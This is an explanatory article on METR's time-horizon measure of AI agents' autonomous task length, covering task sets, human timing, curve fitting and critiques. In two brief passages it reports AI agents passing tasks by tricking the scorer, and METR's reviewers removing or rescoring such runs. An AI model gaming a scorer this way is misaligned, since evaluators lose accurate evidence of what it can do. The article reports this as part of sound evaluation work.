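# How long AI models can work without human help, from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and reasoning models

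## What it means for a model to work unaided

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and what dangers might follow. It measures how much work a model can do without help by how long the same work takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. From the results it estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the time horizon at 2 seconds for GPT-2, one of the best language models of 2019, and at about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time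 horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks. GPT-3, from 2020, managed tasks of a few seconds, and GPT-4, from 2023, managed tasks of a few minutes.

"Unaided" here means that a person writes the instructions and supplies the files, and then nobody answers the model's questions, points out its mistakes or tells it that the job is done. METR (2026) noted in a January list of the measure's limitations that none of the tasks involved interaction with a person. The time horizon therefore doesn't measure how well a model would do with occasional guidance from a manager, which is how most people complete long tasks.

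### From language model to agent

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. In training, it processes an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and guesses each next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right guess more likely. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, equated with about 3,000 years of human reading. The result is a program that continues text. It may write a plausible script for cleaning up a data file, but on its own it can't open the file, run the script or find out that it crashed.

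To work unaided, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The scaffold shows the model its instructions and the current state of the computer, and the model writes a command. The scaffold then runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text. A model run this way is called an agent.

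Early models are useless as agents. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the time horizon paper, says GPT-2 "totally flops" in an agent loop (AXRP podcast, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded September 2025). To measure it, METR needed questions that a text predictor can answer in one go, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password (the options include credentials.txt and main.py). A tester can give GPT-2 the question and check which option it rates as most probable. The two seconds for GPT-2 and the hours for recent models therefore come from slightly different procedures, and Rein concedes that the comparison isn't perfectly direct.

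Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make a model, as opposed to running it afterwards. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. GPT-4 took far more training compute than GPT-3.

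In reinforcement learning, a different way of training, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned this way from about 5 million games against itself. Since 2024 AI companies have relied on reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer or act. OpenAI's o1 (2024) was the first prominent one, followed by o3. Roughly, GPT-3 is little more than a text predictor, GPT-4 is a bigger one that people began to run in scaffolds in 2023, and the reasoning models had extra training aimed at problems with many steps.

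### Human time, running time and steps

One of METR's tasks is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. Kwa and colleagues list its human time, the time a skilled person needs, as 56 minutes. This figure doesn't depend on which model attempts the task or how fast the model runs.

An agent that gets the script right will probably finish much sooner. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent were four times faster, to take an illustrative figure, the conversion script would take it 14 minutes. METR doesn't report running times because they vary too much with the setup and the company hosting the model. Faster chips would shorten a model's running time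 without changing its time horizon.

The number of steps is also a separate matter. A person writing this script would try a few lines, run them, check the output, look something up and try again, perhaps dozens of times. An agent can often write the whole script in one go and needs to look up less. METR says this is a large part of why agents finish sooner. Rein told AXRP that agents take roughly 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a good deal of reasoning before each one.

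The number of steps in a task is arguably closer than the time it takes to what METR wants to measure. Rein is puzzled that models can solve olympiad mathematics, which very few people can do, but still fail at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Ranking tasks by how few people can do them would miss this. METR instead times people who already have the relevant expertise, so the measure depends more on how much they have to do than on how much they have to know. Rein thinks of how much they have to do roughly as the number of actions a task requires, but he finds that number hard to define, and time is easier to agree on.

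A model can also run for a long time on a task that a person could finish quickly. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude playing Pokémon. Claude spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, often repeating what it had already done. Measured by running time, that would count as hours of autonomous work.

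In a January 2026 note, METR describes a time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. The note explicitly rejects the reading that a time horizon is how long an agent can act autonomously. A model with a 27-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 27 hours. It might also be able to run for a week, but its time horizon would not show whether the work would be useful.

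### One long task or many short ones

Because METR counts only serial work, many short tasks don't add up to a long one. If a model solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row, METR would call this a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task. It treats a search for a few facts in a ten-million-word text the same way. In both cases, many people or many copies of the model could split the work without losing anything. In a long task in METR's sense, later steps depend on earlier ones. The typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

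This rule is clear enough for an hour's work but less clear for longer tasks, because they are generally easier to divide among people. Cotra, who has since joined METR, explained this in March 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Debugging one failing test can't sensibly be divided, because the right next step depends on everything that came before it. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they keep overlapping, and one person is probably still fastest. A month of software work divides fairly well. Projects of several years should nearly always be divided, and Cotra suspects that most of them are really bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, much as a school test with a hundred questions is a hundred 30-second tasks. Her best candidate for a real year-long task is a mathematician working on one hard conjecture until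 the breakthrough comes.

If Cotra is right, a time horizon of a few weeks could be enough for much longer projects. Agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it. Cotra doesn't expect this to work fully. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that isn't in the written tickets, and dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. But she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since agents are cheap to run and can keep far more records than any human team would have the patience for.

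For this reason, one of her METR colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need. The choice has hardly mattered for tasks of up to about 20 hours, because a team would finish them barely faster than one person. The best time horizons of late 2026 are already longer than that, so a task's length in hours is becoming less well defined.

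### Earlier attempts to rank AI by task length

The idea of ranking AI by how long its tasks take people predates METR's work. Kwa and colleagues credit three earlier pieces of writing, two of them 2020 reports for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Those two reports were about how much computing power it would take to build AI that transforms the economy.

Carlsmith's report covers the running of such a system. He estimated how many operations per second would be enough to match what the human brain can do, found figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible, and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would suffice. He left the cost of training to Cotra, and it is in her report that a "horizon" appears, as one factor in a formula:

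$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the computation the model performs per second when it runs at human pace, $P$ is its number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. $H$ is the "effective horizon length", the number of seconds of experience in one example. More exactly, it is the average amount of data the model must process before training can distinguish a small change that improves the model from one that makes it worse.

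Cotra considered a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, since a person needs hours of play to get good at an unfamiliar game. With 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per second, training the model would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at an optimistic estimate of 2020 prices. A one-second horizon would cut the cost by a factor of 3,600. For transformative AI, she considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

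Cotra's horizon is a different quantity from METR's, which measures what a finished model can do. Hers describes a training problem and helps to predict how much compute training will take. The two can differ widely even for the same activity. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra guessed that the horizon for learning to handle one would be much shorter, because much of the learning is just producing sensible English, and feedback on that arrives with nearly every token. By her figures, OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota learned to play whole matches of around 20 minutes with a training horizon of only about two minutes. She came closer to METR's usage in a footnote on GPT-3, observing that the tasks it could do were mostly ones a person would finish in under a minute.

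The present usage comes more directly from Richard Ngo, as AI Futures Project also notes. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed a scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system is a "t-AGI" if it can outdo most experts at most intellectual tasks when each expert gets only time t. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at trivia and at recognising objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams, short articles and most of the individual tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He limited only the human's time, whereas METR also stops each of the AI's runs at a set limit on time and text.

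He expected length to matter because staying coherent over time is hard, even for people, and because the longer a language model's episode runs, the further it drifts from anything in the training data. He also expected training on long tasks to take more computation and calendar time.

Ngo's standard is much stricter than METR's. A t-AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of mental work, whereas a model reaches a given time horizon by succeeding half the time on a particular set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues say that their forecast of a one-month horizon concerns software tasks and is not a forecast of one-month AGI.

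A commenter on Ngo's post objected that a task's length doesn't show what kind of work it involves. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor might each take a month. The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon but thought language models would never do the research, because a researcher spends the month building up concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but he expected the gaps to be shorter than someone without his framework would predict. He also doubted the example, replying that AI might soon summarise a long book passably, but that it would be significantly longer before AI could match the summary an expert could write in a month, because the expert would be building up new concepts too.

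## The tasks and the people who time them

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, based on TH1, a collection of 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues put together from three sources.

The shortest 66 tasks, which METR calls software atomic actions, are single steps in a programmer's work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Some are multiple-choice questions like the one about the password file. Others involve filling in a missing word of code or doing a simple sum. METR wrote them for the earliest models, since even GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer. To avoid favouring the models, the writers didn't look at any model's answers until they had finished. They then dropped 5 of their 71 questions because more than one person had failed them.

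Another 97 tasks, from a minute to 30 hours long, come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR collection that covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each task has written instructions, starter files such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. METR aimed to make the tasks realistic rather than as hard as possible, and it expects people with a few years' experience to be able to do most of them. Many tasks come in families, such as making a 3-by-3 crossword and a 5-by-5 one. Models tend to do similarly well or badly across a family, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

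The last seven tasks are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each set at eight hours. One task is to restore as much performance as possible to a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that stand for each token). People had eight hours to score as high as they could, rather than being timed until they finished. A model passes if it reaches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The people could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be a little high.

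Kwa and colleagues give these examples of tasks at different lengths:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data, working out the rules from examples |
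| 8 hours | Write custom GPU code to make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster |

Tasks that take under a minute mostly test professional knowledge. Only tasks that take about an hour or more could be worthwhile projects on their own.

### How METR times people

METR calls the people it times "baseliners". They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. According to Nathan Witkin's critical 2026 essay *Against the METR graph*, METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks.

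A baseliner works in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR records the screen and sound to catch cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. This set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for the very short software atomic actions. METR's own employees did those in a web app that times them only while they read the question and choose an answer. In all, TH1 draws on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. An author of the paper said the timing cost over $150,000, in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a post by someone who had written one of the tasks.

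To get from the attempts to a single human time, METR throws out the failures and takes the geometric mean of the rest. Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in 24, 60 and 150 minutes, and the fourth gives up after three hours. METR ignores the fourth person, multiplies the other three times together and takes the cube root:

$$\sqrt[3]{24 \times 60 \times 150} = 60 \text{ minutes}$$

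The ordinary average would be 78 minutes, because the slowest person's time raises it. People's times on a task tend to vary by ratios, so taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long. The geometric mean suits data like that, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR estimates that using the ordinary average would make the human times about 25% longer.

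METR gives two reasons for discarding failures. It would need far more attempts to work out how a person's chance of success rises with time spent. It also thinks that many baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme added to these failures, because someone who was stuck could often earn more by guessing or by quitting and moving on to another task.

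### What changed in TH1.1

By the end of 2025 the best models were failing few of the tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger collection, TH1.1. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by tricking the scorer.

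The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 31 have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. METR reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) argues against taking that figure literally, partly because so many of the human times are estimates. METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1, and Kinniment and colleagues have since used a new, harder collection, TH2.

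When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for the same models changed too. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Growth therefore looks faster, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but found that this made little difference. It thinks the results changed because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

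### Too few tasks at some lengths

*How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by shash42, criticizes TH1 for having only 14 tasks with human times between one and four hours, the range of the best models' time horizons during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of just under an hour, passed about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It never passed any of the six tasks of two to four hours, which came mostly from cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its models in hacking for safety reasons. If so, the model's time horizon partly reflects what Anthropic chose to teach it.

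The post's title refers to METR's published descriptions of the HCAST tasks. A company could buy or generate training material on the same topics, and passing one or two more tasks would noticeably raise its model's time horizon. The writer doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. AI companies already train hard on cybersecurity and machine learning because they want those skills, and the writer worries that METR is measuring exactly what the companies are working on.

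METR largely accepts this. One of the paper's authors replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks was one of the main reasons people read too much into time horizons. METR added in a January note that companies can use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which it says is hard. The note's author also has "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

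Tasks are also sparse at the short end, which matters for GPT-4. Most of the software atomic actions take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes, with little in between. Even where there are tasks, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models to work out how hard each TH1.1 task is for AI in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

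Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of the baseliners and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may be part of the explanation, since one task could take several minutes longer than another that is equally hard.

Some tasks may also have appeared in the models' training data, and a model that has memorised an answer will look more capable than it is. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST families in TH1. Eleven of those have solutions online, and another ten have only the problem online.

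In March 2026, METR tested how much its time horizon estimates depend on tasks whose solutions are public (METR, 2026). These make up 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1. Leaving them out moved most models' time horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from the RE-Bench tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's best guess is that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem, and that with so few long tasks, five are enough to move the result by 40%.

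The HCAST contributor tried a stricter version of the test, keeping only the atomic actions and the HCAST tasks that METR classes as fully private. On the long-run trend, the forecast date for a one-month time horizon moved back by about half a year. This is mildly reassuring, but the result is very noisy because only 32 of the 170 tasks in TH1 are fully private HCAST tasks.

### Whether the human times are too long

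Witkin mainly criticizes the human times. Each HCAST task has about three successful attempts, mostly by people in METR's own professional circle, and Witkin thinks it absurd to describe the resulting times as how long the tasks take "humans". Witkin also argues that the times are too long, because METR paid the baseliners by the hour and they didn't know the work well enough.

People were paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Everyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people had spent on the task, and the fastest person got the full rate multiplied by that average. Witkin says that because only one person can be fastest, the others do better by going slowly, but this isn't obvious. If three people earn $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, being fastest is worth $320, while taking an extra hour is worth $80. With only two rivals,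 trying to win looks like a reasonable bet. Kwa and colleagues also found that the scheme encouraged people to give up early, which would remove some slow attempts from the data.

Witkin has much better evidence on the second point, from METR. Kwa and colleagues took five recent problems from the code they used for their own analysis and split one of them in two. They recorded how long the staff who maintain that code took to fix each problem, and gave some of the same problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes. The contractors were competent, but they had never seen the code and had to look up tools that the maintainers used every day.

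The researchers also gave the problems to three AI models from 2024. The models did roughly as well as their time horizons would predict from the contractors' times, but much worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. The easiest problem for the maintainers was to add simple comments to ten files, which took under five minutes. A contractor needed an hour and a half, and the models failed it about 30 times out of 30. Unlike the contractors, the models seemed to know the tools, but they had trouble working within a large body of code.

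On its results page, METR agrees that its human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. The code-fix experiment supports the measure when it is interpreted this way, since the contractors' times were the better guide to what the models could do, but a handful of problems is weak evidence. The experiment also shows how much the measure can mislead an employer. In Witkin's example, a model can sometimes do a task that takes a baseliner five hours. If an engineer with the right background would need only one hour, the model saves the employer one hour. HCAST tasks are supposed to need little background, so the gap should be smaller there than for METR's own code. Even so, the baseliners in the 50 recordings spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves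 of things they needed to know.

### Failed attempts and estimated times

Discarding failures has the opposite effect, making the measured times shorter. On the longer tasks, more than half of the baseliners often failed, and those who succeeded were probably quicker than average. METR generally paid for up to eight hours per task, which excludes the slowest attempts. The HCAST contributor points out that a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them 1 to 100 hours would have about the same measured time, because METR would see only the attempts that succeeded within the limit.

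Kwa and colleagues calculated the baseliners' time horizon the same way as the models' and got about an hour and a half. That seems much too low for professionals with up to eight hours to work. They attribute this to the incentive to give up, but concede that some of the failures probably reflect real difficulty and that the times for long tasks may therefore be too short.

If nobody succeeds at a task, or nobody tries it, METR estimates the time. It did this for 21 tasks in TH1, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share in TH1.1 at 29%. The estimates can be rough. No baseliner completed the HCAST contributor's task, which has an easy version that METR lists at 18 hours and a hard version that it lists at 10. METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they reported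 honestly but dislikes having had the incentive.

In its March note, METR compares estimated and actual times for tasks that have both an estimate and successful attempts. About 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, as far as METR can tell. Times from a single baseliner aren't much more accurate, with about 80% within a factor of three, though averaging several people's times helps.

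Errors of this size matter most for the longest tasks. A task can rank among the longest because it takes very long or because someone overestimated its time, so the longest times are likely to be too long on average. When METR capped human times at eight hours, recent models' time horizons fell by 10 to 15%. A simulation of the noise suggested that correcting for it might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

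### What the errors do to the trend

If all baseliners took twice as long as the right expert, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would be the same, because the ratios between models' time horizons wouldn't change. Readers of the first version of Witkin's essay made this defence of METR's chart, and Witkin replied that the errors are probably uneven. Nobody can do a three-second task much faster than anyone else, but the right expert might finish an eight-hour task in a fraction of the time. The true growth would then be slower than METR reports.

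Witkin is right that uneven errors would matter, but they would have to be large to change the trend much over the whole chart. Suppose METR has the one-minute tasks right, but its eight-hour tasks really take two hours. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings, and going from one minute to two hours takes 6.9. The true doubling time would then be about 29% longer than METR's, even though the long tasks are wrong by a factor of four. METR's January note makes the same argument, based on task lengths that span a factor of roughly 10,000.

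The recent part of the trend is less secure because most of the longer tasks have estimated times, not measured ones. A consistent error in those estimates could misstate how much progress sped up in 2025. For example, if the estimates for one-hour tasks were right but the eight-hour tasks really took two hours, METR would count three doublings when there had been only one, and the true doubling time would be three times as long. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, raised a version of this concern, according to the January note.

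In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which recalculated METR's results without treating the human times as exact. The new analysis allowed for the small number of attempts per task, the failures and the estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is less than it changed when METR changed the tasks.

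The time horizons were less stable. If the baseliners as a group were faster or slower than they should be by as much as individual people typically differ, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times, which Witkin had predicted would be "enormous", made the margins of error on the time horizons 14% wider. Those margins were already very wide, and this calculation can't correct for having recruited the wrong kind of people.

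ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, and has asked METR for the data. If stronger baseliners did get the harder tasks, the long tasks would take a typical baseliner longer than METR's figures suggest, and time horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

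## From success rates to a time horizon

Every model fails some tasks that are shorter than others it passes. OpenAI's o3 has a time horizon of 110 minutes, but it passed several tasks that take people more than four hours, and even strong models sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy. METR fits a curve to these mixed results to get a single length.

### Scoring the runs and fitting the curve

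METR first tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks, to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. According to METR's results page, it then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set (eight in the original paper). Software and human reviewers look for runs that passed by tricking the scorer, and METR rescores them where necessary.

METR counts every run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR usually sets the pass mark at the target it gave the baseliners. An agent that just misses the target therefore gets the same result as one that did nothing.

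METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of a task's human time. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps are equal multiples, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. Kwa and colleagues use this formula:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's predicted chance of success on a task, $t$ is the task's human time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It turns zero into 50%, large positive numbers into nearly 100% and large negative numbers into nearly zero. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. With natural logarithms, and writing $b$ for $\beta$, the same curve is

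$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

For each model, a computer searches for the values of $h$ and $b$ that would make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Take a made-up model with $h$ = 4 hours and $b$ = 0.8. A 16-hour task is four times as long as the time horizon, and 4 to the power of 0.8 is about 3.03. The predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 3.03), or about 25%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

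| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% |
| 40 hours | 14% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at four hours. It completes three quarters of one-hour tasks and one in seven of those that take a working week.

### From 50% to 80% and beyond

The curve also gives a time horizon for any other success rate. For a success rate $p$, the formula is

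$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/b}$$

For an 80% success rate, the bracket equals one quarter, so the made-up model's 80% time horizon is 4 hours × 0.25^1.25, or about 42 minutes. The same test results can give a headline figure of four hours or 42 minutes, depending on how often the model has to succeed.

The ratio of the 50% time horizon to the 80% time horizon depends only on $b$. It is 4 when $b$ is 1, 5.7 when $b$ is 0.8 and about 10 when $b$ is 0.6. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports GPT-5's time horizons on TH1 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a $b$ of about 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6 has a much shallower curve. Its 50% time horizon on TH1.1 is 12 hours, but the figures in METR's March note imply an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes.

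For the models up to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The doubling times were almost the same, at 204 and 207 days respectively. This match adds little independent confirmation of the trend, because METR fits only two numbers per model. If $b$ is similar for all models, the 80% time horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% one and has to grow at the same rate.

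Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January note, makes a similar point and calls the 80% time horizon "kind of an afterthought". If a model improves only at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower, and its 80% time horizon can fall although the model is no worse at anything. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR has too few tasks to fit one well. Fitting one would also be slow, because METR's analysis already involves about 300,000 separate fits.

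Time horizons at higher success rates can't yet be measured properly. By the formula, the made-up model's 99% time horizon is 46 seconds. But Kwa estimates that measuring 99% time horizons properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and TH1.1 has only 228 tasks in total. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of a broken scorer, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% time horizon would be zero.

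This matters because Kwa thinks that some work isn't worth automating unless the success rate is at least 98%, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. METR expects time horizons at such rates to follow the same trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons do. But the formula links those two horizons closely, so their agreement is weak evidence about the trend at 99%.

### What "half the time" means

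A 50% success rate could mean that a model has an even chance of completing every task, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never the other half. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its time horizon. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of these tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same thing across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time. This would happen about 60% of the time if each run were an independent draw with the chance of success that the curve predicts.

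Trying again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If every attempt were a coin flip, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, the figure is about 62%, assuming that attempts are coin flips on the third of tasks where its results vary. Someone would also have to recognise which attempt had worked. But a user who learns which kinds of task a model can do will succeed on those much more than half the time.

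Differences between tasks of the same length also make the 80% time horizon ambiguous. It could be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty, or a task picked at random. Suppose that one-hour tasks are equally often easy, average or hard, and that a model passes them 98%, 80% and 25% of the time. Its chance on an average task is 80%, but its chance on a random one is only 68%, because the hard tasks lower the rate far more than the easy ones can raise it. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore one hour by the first definition and shorter by the second. At 50%, the two definitions give the same length, since the easy tasks raise the rate as much as the hard ones lower it.

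Someone about to give a model an unfamiliar task should care about the random one. METR's curve comes fairly close to this, because METR fits it to easy and hard tasks together, and the spread in difficulty makes the curve shallower. But some of the spread comes from errors in the human times. If a task listed at one hour really takes four, failures on it also make the curve shallower, though they shouldn't. The right 80% time horizon therefore depends on how much of the spread is real. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March note, guesses that removing the errors would raise 80% time horizons by about 20%, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

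### Error bars

METR has a limited sample of tasks, and a different sample would have given different time horizons. It uses a method called the bootstrap to estimate how much they might have differed. A computer draws task families at random from the real ones to make an imaginary test, in which some families appear several times and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs on each task, then fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting time horizons is the 95% confidence interval.

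These intervals are wide. For most models they extend about a factor of two in each direction, and they grew as fewer tasks remained that the best models could fail. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The long tasks added in TH1.1 helped narrow the intervals, and METR (2026) reported that the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

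For Claude Opus 4.6, which came next, Cotra gives a time-horizon interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so more than half of that range is extrapolation.

The growth rate is much more certain than any one model's time horizon, because the errors are largely shared across models. Models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. If METR's two-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, the time horizon of every model that can attempt them will be too long, but the ratios between models will change much less. Kwa and colleagues can therefore give a fairly narrow interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, around their estimate of 207.

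Shared errors also make comparisons between two models somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. But Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Kwa regards the long-run growth rate as the paper's main result, and that rate would hardly change if GPT-2's time horizon were half a second or three seconds instead of two.

The bootstrap captures only the random variation that comes from sampling tasks like METR's. It doesn't account for flaws shared by all the tasks, errors in the human times, or a badly chosen curve.

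### Whether the curve fits

The logistic curve has to fall smoothly, but real results don't always. According to *How to game the METR plot*, this is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon came out at under an hour. Fitting the curve to the model's failures on tasks of two to four hours pulled it well below the model's actual results on shorter tasks.

Very short tasks cause a different problem, because models occasionally fail them even though the curve predicts almost certain success. The fitting method penalizes a curve much more heavily for failures that the curve made very unlikely. On the usual logarithmic measure, a failure with a predicted chance of one in a thousand counts ten times as much as one with a predicted chance of one in two. A few mistakes on easy tasks are therefore enough to make the whole curve shallower, which tends to lengthen a strong model's 50% time horizon and shorten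 its 80% time horizon.

Barry tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

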